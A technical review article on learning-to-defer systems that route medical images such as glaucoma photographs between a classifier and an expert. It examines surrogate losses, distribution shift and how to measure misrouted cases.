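# Do jointly trained deferral policies misroute cases when the data change? The experimental evidence

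## How a classifier and its deferral rule are trained together

Learning to defer trains a machine-learning system either to answer a case itself or to hand it to an expert, taking into account how often the expert errs or what the expert's time costs. Glaucoma screening is one possible use. Glaucoma damages sight slowly, and patients tend to notice only at a late stage, when treatment can halt or slow the disease but cannot reverse the damage. The organisers of *AIROGS* (2023), a public competition in automated glaucoma screening, therefore argue for finding patients early. This requires photographing the backs of many eyes, most of them healthy, and examining every photograph. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) trained systems that read these photographs and either return a diagnosis or pass the case to a doctor.

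The classifier predicts the label, here glaucoma or no glaucoma. The rejector decides whether to leave each case to the classifier or defer it to an expert, which can be a person, a simulated person or a stronger model.

Suppose the clinic buys a new camera, or the pictures start to come out blurred. The rejector can then misroute photographs, either by keeping one that only the doctor would have read correctly or by sending the doctor one that only the classifier would have read correctly. Few experiments directly test whether systems that learn the two parts together misroute more cases when the data no longer resemble the training data, or how much accuracy and coverage (the share of cases the classifier keeps) they lose. Judging these experiments requires knowing what the training is meant to achieve.

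### The loss and the best possible rule

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer as an improvement on rejection learning, an older method in which a model abstains whenever its own confidence is too low. They argued that the decision should also depend on how accurate the human expert is. For example, if a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

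Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the aim into the form that most later work uses. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its true label, $m$ for the expert's answer, $h$ for the classifier and $r$ for the rejector, with $r(x)=1$ meaning "defer". The 0-1 deferral loss is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{h(x)\neq y}\,\mathbf{1}_{r(x)=0}+\mathbf{1}_{m\neq y}\,\mathbf{1}_{r(x)=1}\right].$$

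Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. A kept case therefore adds one to the total if the classifier is wrong, and a deferred case adds one if the expert is wrong, so the average over all cases is the error rate of the whole system.

The rule that minimises this loss follows from looking at one input at a time. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ has label $k$. The best classifier picks the most probable label, so keeping the case carries an error of $1-\max_k \eta_k(x)$. Deferring carries an error of one minus the expert's chance of being right on that input, $\mathbb{P}(M=Y\mid x)$. The smaller error wins:

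$$r^*(x)=1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{P}(M=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k \eta_k(x).$$

The Bayes-optimal rule, the best possible with full knowledge of the probabilities, is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. If a photograph shows a healthy eye with probability 0.8, the system should defer to a doctor who is right on such pictures 90% of the time, but classify the picture itself if the doctor is right only 70% of the time. An expert can be more accurate than even the best possible classifier, because the expert may have information that the input lacks, such as the patient's history or a pressure reading.

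### Training with one extra output

Gradient descent cannot train a network directly on the 0-1 loss, because it needs a loss that changes smoothly and the 0-1 loss changes in jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, chosen so that minimising it also minimises the 0-1 loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. A network for $K$ labels gets $K+1$ outputs, the last of which stands for "defer" and carries the symbol $\perp$. The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive shares $p_1,\dots,p_K,p_\perp$ that add up to one. For a single training example the loss is

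$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbf{1}_{m=y}\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the share of the true label rises. The second term falls as the share of "defer" rises, and it applies only when the expert answered the example correctly, so the network trains as a plain classifier on examples that the expert gets wrong. On examples that the expert gets right, the two terms compete because the shares have a fixed sum, so raising one means lowering others. At test time, the system defers if the "defer" output is at least as large as every class output.

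Averaged over many examples with the same $x$, the competition settles at

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+\mathbb{P}(M=Y\mid x)},\qquad p_\perp(x)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(M=Y\mid x)}{1+\mathbb{P}(M=Y\mid x)}.$$

The denominators are equal, so comparing the outputs is the same as comparing the two probabilities in the Bayes-optimal rule. In the example of the healthy eye, with label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a doctor who is right nine times in ten, the shares are about 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, so the system defers. A surrogate whose minimiser agrees with the optimal rule in this way is Bayes-consistent. This property is limited because, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out in a paper on deferral to several experts, it assumes a search over all possible functions, whereas a real system searches a restricted family with a finite sample.

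Training the two parts together can help when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data, as a toy example from Mozannar and Sontag shows. The data fall into two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The classifier can only draw a straight boundary, and when it is trained alone on both groups, it fits neither. Joint training with the rejector allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. To encourage this division of labour, Mozannar and Sontag add a weight $\alpha$ to the first term on examples that the expert gets right; at $\alpha=0$ those examples do not contribute to the classifier's training. In 200 simulated problems of this type, joint training with $\alpha=0$ beat separately trained confidence scores by an average of 6.39 percentage points of system accuracy, which is accuracy over all cases with the expert's answers counted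 on the deferred ones. However, the classifier will do badly on the cases it has not been trained to fit if the rejector does not defer them.

Joint training also does better with small samples. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the joint system reached 70.12%, compared with 62.33% for the separate scores. The joint method also needs one network instead of two. All of these comparisons used test data from the same source as the training data.

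The softmax version can produce impossible estimates of the expert's chance of being right. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) derives this estimate as $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, where $p_\perp$ is the softmax share given to "defer". The softmax allows $p_\perp$ to exceed one half, which pushes the estimate above 100%. In a CIFAR-10 simulation, this happened on 39.4% of the test images. The paper's one-vs-all variant replaces the shared softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no predictors, one for each label and one for "the expert is right", so every estimate stays between zero and one. The deferral rule still compares the largest outputs, and this loss is also Bayes-consistent. The average gap between the estimated and actual frequency of correct expert answers was 3.01% with the one-vs-all variant, compared with 7.58% for the softmax version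 with its impossible values capped at one.

The shared design is still the usual one. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) describe it as very well established but argue against it. They show that the softmax loss gives extra weight to examples on which experts are right. If six of eight experts answer correctly, the example counts seven times as much as in ordinary classification. If there is only one expert and it is right, the example counts twice as much. Such examples tend to be easy ones, far from the boundary where the choice between keeping and deferring is hard.

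### One stage or two

The methods described so far use joint, or one-stage, training, which fits the classifier and the rejector with a single loss. Two-stage training fits the classifier first, then keeps it fixed while training the rejector. It is usually chosen because retraining a large model just to add a deferral option can be prohibitively expensive.

The optimal rule changes slightly when the classifier is fixed. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states that the rule is then to defer when the classifier's expected loss on $x$ exceeds the expert's by at least $c$, the penalty for consulting the expert. With $c=0$ and errors as the loss, the rejector compares the expert's chance of being right with that of the actual classifier, rather than the best possible one. The rejector therefore adapts to the classifier, which no longer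 adapts to the expert.

Two-stage methods vary in design. In the version that Wundram and Baumgartner tested, the first stage is an ensemble of several copies of a network, each trained from a different random start. The second stage is a small network that takes the ensemble's outputs and two measures of the ensemble's uncertainty, then either assigns a label itself or defers. Uncertainty thresholding is a simpler alternative with no learned rejector. It defers whenever a separately computed uncertainty score passes a cut-off.

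### Training without the expert's answers

The losses above require the expert's prediction for each training example, but large medical datasets often have only one reference label per image. The usual workaround is a fixed penalty for deferring. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) uses a general penalty $c(x,y)$. If the penalty is one when the expert errs and zero otherwise, the result is the 0-1 deferral loss. If it is a constant $c$, the loss no longer depends on the expert's predictions, and the optimal rule is to defer when the probability of the most likely label is at most $1-c$.

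Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to rejection learning, or learned abstention, when the expert has the same loss on every example. A system trained under that assumption can learn where the classifier is weak but not where the doctor is weak, so it has no way to pick out the photographs that a doctor would misread and leave them to the classifier.

Both learned systems in the glaucoma study are of this kind. The one-stage loss, which comes from the 2024 paper, is

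$$-\alpha\log p_y(x)-(1-\alpha)\log\bigl(p_y(x)+p_\perp(x)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ now plays the part of the constant cost and has nothing to do with Mozannar and Sontag's weight. The first term falls only if the true label gains share. The second falls equally well if "defer" gains it. Raising $\alpha$ strengthens the first term and discourages deferral. The two-stage loss is Mozannar and Sontag's with the indicator of a correct expert replaced by a constant $\beta$. Its minimiser defers when the best label probability is at most $\beta$, as though the doctor were right on every photograph with that same probability, so raising $\beta$ encourages deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner describe both numbers as costs, though they pull in opposite directions.

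The one-stage loss also has a weaker guarantee in this setting than its history suggests. The 2024 proof of Bayes-consistency covers the logarithmic form when the cost is the expert's error. For arbitrary costs, including constants, it covers only a related loss that uses $1-p$ in place of $-\log p$. With two labels and a cost of 0.3, for example, the optimal rule defers whenever the best label probability is 70% or lower, but minimising the logarithmic form gives a cut-off of about 60%. We should therefore expect some imperfect deferral from this loss even before the data change.

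### What a change in the data does to the optimal rule

The simplest kind of change is covariate shift. In the definition that *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives, the distribution of the inputs differs between the old data and the new, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\neq P_{\text{train}}(x),\qquad P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x).$$

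A clinic that begins to see many patients with cataracts will collect more hazy photographs. If a given hazy photograph is as likely to indicate glaucoma as it was before, this is a pure covariate shift. A change in the expert is a separate problem. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) holds the task fixed and lets the expert's accuracy vary over time, for instance through fatigue, so the best classifier stays the same but the best rejector changes.

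Pure covariate shift does not change the Bayes-optimal rule at any input. The rule compares two probabilities at a given $x$, and neither depends on how often that $x$ occurs. The label probabilities at $x$ stay the same by the definition of covariate shift. The expert's probability of being correct also stays the same if we assume that doctors read a given photograph as well as they did before. In two-stage training, a fixed classifier's probability of being correct on a given input does not change either, so the same reasoning applies.

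A shift in the data can still change the system's overall accuracy, deferral rate and misrouting rate considerably. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of clear photographs and 70% of hazy ones, while the doctor is right on 90% and 85%. The best rule keeps the clear photographs and defers the hazy ones. If the share of hazy photographs rises from 20% to 50%, the deferral rate rises with it, and system accuracy falls from 93% to 90%. Because the rule relies on probabilities, it sometimes misroutes a case, for example by keeping a clear photograph that only the doctor would have got right. If the classifier and the doctor make errors independently, the share of misrouted cases rises from 5.7% to 7.5%. The same rule is best before and after the shift, so a fall in accuracy or a jump in deferrals does not prove that a deferral rule is broken.

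Any misrouting beyond that floor must come from errors in the learned approximation, where the network's outputs rank the two probabilities incorrectly on the new inputs. According to the 2021 paper on biomarkers, a model flexible enough to represent the true relation will still predict optimally after a covariate shift, given sufficient training data. An over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input space and predict poorly when the new data lie elsewhere. Mozannar and Sontag's straight-line classifier is deliberately over-constrained, since its advantage comes from fitting one group and neglecting the other. Modern networks are far more flexible, but their training data are finite, and Bayes-consistency gives no guarantee for kinds of photograph missing from the training set.

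Blur, noise and new cameras seldom cause pure covariate shift. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) classify a new scanner or imaging protocol as acquisition shift, which they distinguish from a change in the patients or in the people who label the images. A new camera produces a different picture of the same eye. If it makes every optic nerve look paler, healthy eyes could take on an appearance that came mostly from diseased eyes on the old camera. The label probabilities at a given input would then change, and so would the optimal rule.

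Such changes also affect how readable a case is, for people as well as models. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) analysed 19,408 photographs from Thailand's screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Retina specialists judged about a fifth of them too poor to grade. The ungradable share ranged from roughly 6% to 43% across cameras, although the patients also differed between cameras, so the equipment does not explain the whole spread. A doctor who receives only a blurred photograph may do little better than the classifier, so that deferring the case gains little, whereas a doctor who can call the patient back and take another picture is a much stronger expert. An experiment that corrupts the classifier's input but leaves the doctor's accuracy unchanged in effect assumes that the doctor can retake the picture. It will therefore make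 deferral look more useful than it would be in a clinic where the doctor has only the same bad picture.

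## How misrouting is measured

If the classifier and the expert are both right about a case, or both wrong, the result is the same whoever handles it. Routing matters only when exactly one of them is right. Researchers who have both answers for each test case can therefore sort the cases into four groups by whether each answer is right, as in this invented example of 1,000 cases before and after a change in the data.

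| Who is right | Effect of deferring | Cases before | Cases after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 800 | 600 |
| Only the classifier | Loses a correct answer | 60 | 50 |
| Only the expert | Gains a correct answer | 100 | 250 |
| Neither | None | 40 | 100 |

Suppose the expert has time for 200 cases. Before the change, the rejector defers 90 of the 100 cases that only the expert gets right and 10 of the 60 that only the classifier gets right. The other 100 deferrals are cases that both or neither would get right, so deferring them doesn't affect accuracy. The system answers 800 + 90 + 50 = 940 cases correctly, or 94%. The best possible figure is 96%, because both the expert and the classifier get the remaining 40 cases wrong. The two-point gap comes from 20 misrouted cases, of which 10 should have gone to the expert and 10 should have stayed with the classifier.

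After the change, the rejector does no better than chance, so its 200 deferrals include a fifth of every group. The expert receives 50 of the 250 cases that only the expert gets right, and 10 of the 50 that only the classifier gets right. System accuracy is now (600 + 50 + 40) / 1,000, or 69%. The best possible accuracy with 200 deferrals is 85%, because the expert can correct at most 200 of the classifier's errors.

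### Harder data or worse routing

System accuracy has fallen by 25 points, but only part of that is due to misrouting. The best possible accuracy fell by 11 points, from 96% to 85%, which no rejector could have prevented. Six of those points come from 60 additional cases that both the model and the expert get wrong. The other five come from the limit on the expert's time, which forces the system to keep 50 cases that only the expert would get right. The remaining 14 points of the drop are due to worse routing, which widened the gap between actual and best possible accuracy from 2 points to 16.

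| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 86% | 65% |
| Expert alone | 90% | 85% |
| 200 random deferrals, on average | 86.8% | 69% |
| Actual system | 94% | 69% |
| Best possible with 200 deferrals | 96% | 85% |

After the change, the system is still more accurate than the classifier alone, at 69% versus 65%. But the expert is 20 points more accurate than the classifier overall, so deferring a random fifth of the cases would also add 4 points on average. The gain is therefore not evidence of the rejector's skill. Before the change, the rejector added 8 points, while random deferral would have added less than 1.

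The best possible figure is also calculated with knowledge of who would be right on each case, while a rejector has only the input. Even the Bayes-optimal rule misroutes some cases, and in the earlier example of hazy photographs its misrouting rose although nothing was wrong with the rule. The 16-point gap between the system and the best possible figure after the change is therefore an upper limit on what better routing could recover.

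Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, measure the effect of deferral as one would measure the effect of a drug. The effect of deferring one case is +1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, and zero otherwise. The average effect over the 200 deferred cases in the example is +0.40 before the change and +0.20 after it. Deferral still helps after the change, but no more than random deferral would, because the expert's overall lead is also 20 points.

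Computing these effects requires both the classifier's and the expert's answers to the same case. Developers can often run the classifier on every case, but the expert answers only the deferred ones. Palomba and colleagues show that this is enough to calculate the effect on each deferred case. It is not enough to count misrouting, however. In the example, developers would find the 10 needless deferrals after the change but miss the 200 cases that the system should have deferred. If the classifier's answers to deferred cases are also missing, Palomba and colleagues compare accuracy just above and just below the rejector's cut-off. This comparison assumes that each party's accuracy changes smoothly around the cut-off, and it estimates the effect only for borderline cases. It therefore misses cases that the system keeps with great confidence and gets wrong, because they lie far from the cut-off.

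### Reading a deferral curve

Many experiments have no expert answers at all. Researchers then plot kept-case accuracy against the deferral rate and look at whether the curve rises. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy over all cases, $c$ the coverage, and $a_{\text{kept}}$ and $a_{\text{def}}$ its accuracy on the kept and the deferred cases. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two:

$$a=c\,a_{\text{kept}}+(1-c)\,a_{\text{def}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_{\text{kept}}-a=\frac{1-c}{c}\,\bigl(a-a_{\text{def}}\bigr).$$

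Kept-case accuracy rises above the classifier's overall accuracy only if the classifier would have done worse than average on the deferred cases. Random deferral gives a flat curve, apart from noise. A falling curve means the system is deferring cases that its classifier handles better than average.

This reading requires every point on the curve to come from the same classifier, as happens when a single network's threshold is varied. In their glaucoma study, however, Wundram and Baumgartner trained a separate model for each deferral cost when they used the learned methods, so differences between points on the curve can reflect changes in the classifier as well as in which cases are deferred.

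The curve also does not measure the expert's accuracy on deferred cases. Suppose that after the change in the example the rejector improves, and all 200 of its deferrals are cases that the classifier gets wrong. Kept-case accuracy is then 650 out of 800, or 81.25%, whichever of the classifier's errors it defers. System accuracy, however, is 85% if the expert gets all 200 right and 75% if the expert gets only 100 right.

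A curve can drop after a shift simply because the classifier has become less accurate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) accounts for this with a ceiling on kept-case accuracy for systems that abstain and have no expert. A perfect ordering would keep all the correct answers before any wrong one, so at coverage $c$ and classifier accuracy $a$, the ceiling is 1 if $c\le a$ and $a/c$ otherwise. At 80% coverage in the example, the ceiling drops from 100% to 81.25% as the classifier's accuracy drops from 86% to 65%.

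Real systems fall short of the ceiling for several reasons, including labels that the input does not determine. Rabanser and Papernot use the term "ranking error" for the part of the shortfall due to poor selection. It is the average chance of a correct answer in the best set of a given size, minus the average chance in the set of the same size that the system kept. Those chances are unknown for real data, but researchers can train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the system's confidence score does, the selection can be improved.

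In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the total shortfall grew as the shift became more severe. That alone does not prove that selection got worse, because the shortfall also depends on the classifier's accuracy. At 80% coverage, random selection falls 14 points short of the ceiling when the classifier is 86% accurate and 16.25 points short when it is 65% accurate, though it is equally unskilled in both cases. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, make the same objection to a common summary score that adds up the shortfall over all coverage levels. The score is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking but still varies with the classifier's accuracy. They prefer to divide the number of kept errors by all cases instead of by the kept ones, which gives the share of cases that end in an undetected mistake.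 On five of their six datasets, a summary based on this figure ranked the competing confidence scores differently.

### When accuracy and balanced accuracy disagree

Plain accuracy can also mislead when a disease is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 photographs show glaucoma, which is about the proportion in Wundram and Baumgartner's data. If the classifier gets 15 of the diseased eyes and 921 of the 970 healthy ones right, its plain accuracy is 93.6%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of 50% on diseased eyes and 94.9% on healthy ones, is about 72%.

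If the rejector defers every photograph that the classifier labels as glaucoma, it defers 64 photographs, of which 15 are labelled correctly and 49 are false alarms. Among the 936 photographs the system keeps, the classifier labels all 921 healthy eyes correctly and misses all 15 diseased eyes.

| | No deferral | All 64 predicted positives deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on kept healthy eyes | 94.9% | 100% |
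| Accuracy on kept diseased eyes | 50% | 0% |
| Plain accuracy on kept cases | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| Balanced accuracy on kept cases | about 72% | 50% |

The classifier was right on only 23% of the deferred photographs, so plain accuracy on the remaining photographs had to rise. For balanced accuracy, the same identity applies within each class separately. Among the diseased eyes, the rejector deferred every photograph the classifier got right and kept every one it got wrong. Those 30 eyes count as much in balanced accuracy as the 970 healthy ones.

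Neither figure shows whether the deferrals helped. If the doctor reads all 64 photographs correctly, the whole system still finds only 15 of the 30 diseased eyes, as the classifier did alone, but it clears all the healthy ones. Balanced accuracy over all cases rises from about 72% to 75%, even though it falls to 50% on the kept cases. The main weakness is that the doctor never sees the 15 diseased eyes the classifier missed. A balanced accuracy curve can therefore fall because the rejector sorts by predicted class, even if most of the cases it defers are the classifier's mistakes. Researchers need the counts for each class to tell whether this is why the curve fell.

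Mozannar and Sontag found that accuracy and AU-ROC ranked deferral methods differently on chest X-rays. A baseline that deferred whenever the classifier's confidence was low had the highest accuracy on the cases it kept. It did worse on AU-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Because most X-rays were negative for a given condition, the classifier was very confident in its negative predictions, and the baseline never deferred them. Diseased cases that the classifier predicted to be negative therefore stayed with it and lowered the AU-ROC.

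### What a valid test needs

To test whether a shift causes misrouting, researchers have to train the classifier and the rejector, and choose the deferral cost and any threshold, using only source data. Tuning on the new data would correct some of the misrouting before it was measured. They then freeze the system and run it on both shifted test data and fresh data from the original source. Without the fresh source data as an in-distribution control, researchers could mistake a rejector that was always poor for one that the shift made worse. Random deferral at the same rate on both sets shows how much of any gain comes merely from handing cases to a better reader.

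The last requirement, expert answers to the shifted inputs, is the hardest to meet. These answers are needed because blur can hamper the expert as well as the classifier. Mou and colleagues note that most work on learning to defer treats the expert's reliability as fixed. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) gives evidence against a related assumption, that people perform equally well whatever cases the system sends them. In its user study, participants who received an uneven mix of cases were less accurate on the more common class. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was partly because people were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical ones. A shift that changes which cases the rejector defers could therefore lower the expert's accuracy even if every image remained as readable as before. Expert answers to a random mix of images would not capture this effect.

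Some experiments with degraded images do not meet the most basic of these conditions, that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Mozannar and Sontag hid the left part of every chest X-ray in both training and testing, so there was no shift. All methods did considerably worse than on whole images, and the jointly trained system kept its lead. These results measure how well the methods perform when information is missing.

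They also ran a second study in which the data did change. They trained on intact X-rays and tested on X-rays with a randomly placed rectangle erased, covering between 10% and 66% of the image. All methods got worse as the rectangle grew. The joint system's lead over the confidence-based baselines shrank in AU-ROC but held steady in the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the positive cases. The shrinking lead is weak evidence that joint training suffers more under shift. The expert was simulated and unaffected by the erasing. It was always right on X-rays showing medical support devices and right 70% of the time on the others. The reported score is the best at any coverage, so it does not come from a fixed cut-off. Because one option was to leave nearly every case to the unaffected expert, the score could hardly fall below a certain level. The study does not report how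 many cases were misrouted.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) used images with moderate noise from CIFAR-10-C, an artificially corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Their system chose between a classifier and three experts, simulated by adding errors to human labels. It reached 65% accuracy, compared with 61% for a baseline that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below one half. However, the algorithm updates itself after every case, so the noisy images were its training data, and the paper reports no run on clean images for comparison. The learned policy also deferred about 95% of the images, compared with 55% for the baseline, so the result mostly reflects how well it chose among the experts.

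## Why joint training could fail on unfamiliar inputs

Few of the papers that propose losses for learning to defer test them on changed data. Soen and colleagues list this among their work's limitations and warn that a shift in the data could considerably reduce performance. Mou and colleagues study change over time, but only in the expert. The case against joint training under shift therefore rests mostly on arguments about what a network learns from the losses, and some of these arguments have much more evidence than others.

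### A rejector that extrapolates

Training constrains a rejector's outputs only on inputs like those in the training set. Suppose a system that distinguishes ten eye conditions uses a single feature $x$, which measures how sharp a photograph looks and ran from 0 to 1 in the training data. The system has learned a deferral margin, the "defer" score minus the best label score, of

$$0.6-2x.$$

The policy defers when the margin is zero or more, which happens when $x$ is at most 0.3. This is sensible within the training range, because the blurred photographs go to the doctor.

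At $x=1.5$ the margin is −2.4. The softmax turns this difference between two scores into a ratio of shares, $e^{2.4}$, so the system favours keeping the case by about 11 to 1. Heavy noise could push $x$ this high, because it adds fine detail that raises many measures of sharpness. The classifier may do very badly on noisy photographs, but its accuracy there doesn't affect the margin. At $x=-1$ the same straight line gives a margin of 2.6, which favours deferring by about 13 to 1. If a new camera takes soft pictures that still show the optic nerve clearly, the system defers those easy cases too, including any that only the classifier would get right.

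Neither ratio is believable. Under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the ratio of the two shares should equal the ratio of the best label's probability to the doctor's chance of being right. A ratio of 11 to 1 for keeping the case would mean that the doctor is right at most 9% of the time, which is worse than guessing among ten labels. A ratio of 13 to 1 for deferring would put the best label's probability below 8%, but the most probable of ten labels must have a probability of at least 10%. The ratio never exceeds about 4 to 1 inside the training range, so the system's most extreme ratios occur where it had no training data.

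Many neural networks behave almost linearly far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, almost always make highly confident predictions there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains why. If we keep multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers, the network eventually reduces to a single linear function plus a constant. From then on, the gap between two outputs generally grows in proportion to the distance, and the output that rises fastest gets nearly all the probability. That output may or may not be "defer". The 2023 paper guarantees that an extra class designed to outweigh the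 others will eventually do so, but the "defer" output of a deferral loss is not designed that way.

Both papers study ordinary classifiers, so applying their results to rejectors is an inference. Neither settles how far an input must be from the training data for the results to apply. Pixel values are bounded, so a blurred photograph may lie close enough to the training data for the rejector to remain reliable. Even without joint training, a rejector trained in a second stage extrapolates, and a confidence threshold defers too few cases when the classifier is overconfident. In joint training, however, one network usually scores both the labels and the option to defer, so distorted features can both make the prediction wrong and keep the case from being deferred. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires something beyond the usual loss, such as the density ratio that Charusaie and Samadi (2024)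 include in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*.

### A classifier that learns less where the expert is good

A wrongly kept case does the most damage if the classifier never learned to handle cases like it. Whether joint training leaves such gaps depends on the loss. At each training step, gradient descent moves every output score up or down. For Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss with one expert, the upward push on score $i$ is

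$$\mathbf{1}_{i=y}+\mathbf{1}_{i=\perp}\mathbf{1}_{m=y}-n\,p_i,$$

where $n$ is 2 if the expert is right about the example and 1 if not.

Suppose a network has ten labels and a "defer" output, each starting with an equal share of 1/11. If the expert is wrong, training pushes the true label up by 0.91 and every other output, including "defer", down by 0.09. If the expert is right, it pushes the true label and "defer" up by 0.82 each, and each wrong label down by 0.18. The true label therefore pulls away from the wrong ones equally fast at first in both cases. The pushes stop when the true label's share reaches 1 if the expert is wrong, or 1/2 if the expert is right. With one expert and no extra cost, then, this loss does not by itself make the classifier neglect the cases that the expert handles well.

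Other losses do. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proposed the loss

$$-2\log\bigl(p_y(x)+\mathbf{1}_{m=y}\,p_\perp(x)\bigr).$$

When the expert is right, the network can satisfy this loss either by predicting the label or by deferring. Suppose "defer" has a 90% share and the true label has 5%. The upward push on the true label is then about 0.005, compared with 0.9 under the softmax loss, so the classifier learns almost nothing from the example. Mozannar and colleagues want this effect because it frees the classifier to specialise, but they warn that the classifier may have high error across a large part of the data. To counter this, they mix in an ordinary cross-entropy loss over the labels alone.

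The one-stage loss in Wundram and Baumgartner's glaucoma study has a similar structure, and its first term preserves some of the training signal. With a weight $\alpha$ of 0.2 on that term, the signal in the same situation would be about 0.19, a fifth of its strength in ordinary classification.

A fixed charge for consulting the expert weakens the classifier in another way. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, added a constant cost $c_0$ to the expert's error. Mozannar and Sontag's loss then gains the term

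$$-c_0\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x),$$

which favours every label, including the wrong ones. This amounts to label smoothing, in which the network trains on a blend of the true label and a uniform spread over all labels. On an input that the expert always gets wrong, the best shares become

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\eta_k(x)+c_0}{1+Kc_0}.$$

With 100 labels and a cost of 0.1, a label that is certain to be true gets a share of only 10%, and each of the others gets 0.9%. The true label still has the largest share, so the loss remains Bayes-consistent, but a network trained on a finite sample can easily rank another label above it. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with a small network that could defer to a larger one. As the cost rose, the small network became much less accurate, even on its own training images. With two labels, the same cost leaves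 the true label with 92%, so screening for a single disease should be affected much less.

In the original version of the loss, the smoothing applies only to examples that the expert gets wrong. It therefore does damage in the cases where the classifier matters most, and it lowers accuracy even if every deferral works.

Adding experts shrinks the labels' shares and the gaps between them, even when consulting the experts is free. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that each label's share settles at its probability divided by one plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. In the earlier example of the healthy eye, twenty such doctors instead of one would cut the label shares from 0.42 and 0.11 to 0.042 and 0.011. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by adding simulated experts who each specialised in five more dog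 breeds. Both the classifier and the whole system got worse, even though the added experts could only raise the best achievable accuracy.

Montreuil and colleagues analyse the same problem through the gradients. With ten labels and twenty experts, each of the thirty outputs starts with a share of 1/30. If all twenty experts are right, the true label and the twenty "defer" outputs each get an upward push of $1-21/30=0.3$. The push on the true label stops once its share reaches 1/21. If all twenty experts are wrong, only the true label gets an upward push, which is 0.97.

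In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the simulated experts largely duplicated one another and were at most about 70% accurate. As the number of experts grew from 8 to 32, the softmax system's coverage fell from 53% to 31% and its system accuracy from 81.5% to 71.2%. A classifier with no deferral option scored about 91%, so deferring lowered accuracy overall even though the data had not changed.

The most extreme over-deferral occurred on CIFAR-10H, which adds labels from human annotators to CIFAR-10 images. With 20 annotators as the experts, a variant called the asymmetric softmax deferred more than 99% of the images. This variant calculates the label probabilities from the label scores alone, but its estimate of each expert's accuracy still falls when the score of any label other than the highest-scoring one rises. Suppose all twenty experts are right about an image and the network estimates each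 one's chance of being right at 90%. Training then corrects twenty errors of 0.1 at once, which puts a combined downward push of 2 on the scores of the labels below the top one. If the true label is among them and takes half of that push, this outweighs the upward push from the ordinary classification term, which is always less than 1. The true label's score then falls, even though every expert got the image right.

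The asymmetric softmax system's classifier was 89% accurate with five annotators but only 47% with twenty. The 47% is an average over five random draws of annotators, and the results varied so widely that accuracy evidently did not collapse in some runs. System accuracy stayed at 95% because the experts answered nearly everything, so the classifier's failure did not show in that figure. The ordinary softmax system deferred about 82% of the images, and the system trained with the loss from Mao, Mohri and Zhong's 2025 paper deferred all of them. The experts were human annotators who had not labelled every image, and Montreuil and colleagues filled the gaps with artificial answers.

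An alternative loss gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output and uses the softmax only for the labels. A system trained with it deferred 47% of the images, and its classifier remained 89% accurate. This loss also trains the classifier and the deferral policy together, so over-deferral is a fault of particular losses, not of joint training in general. Researchers have shown the underfitting and over-deferral only on in-distribution data, and the largest effects required many labels or many experts. A shift could make these problems worse by leaving more cases to a weakened classifier, but this is an inference.

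### A rejector that learns a shortcut

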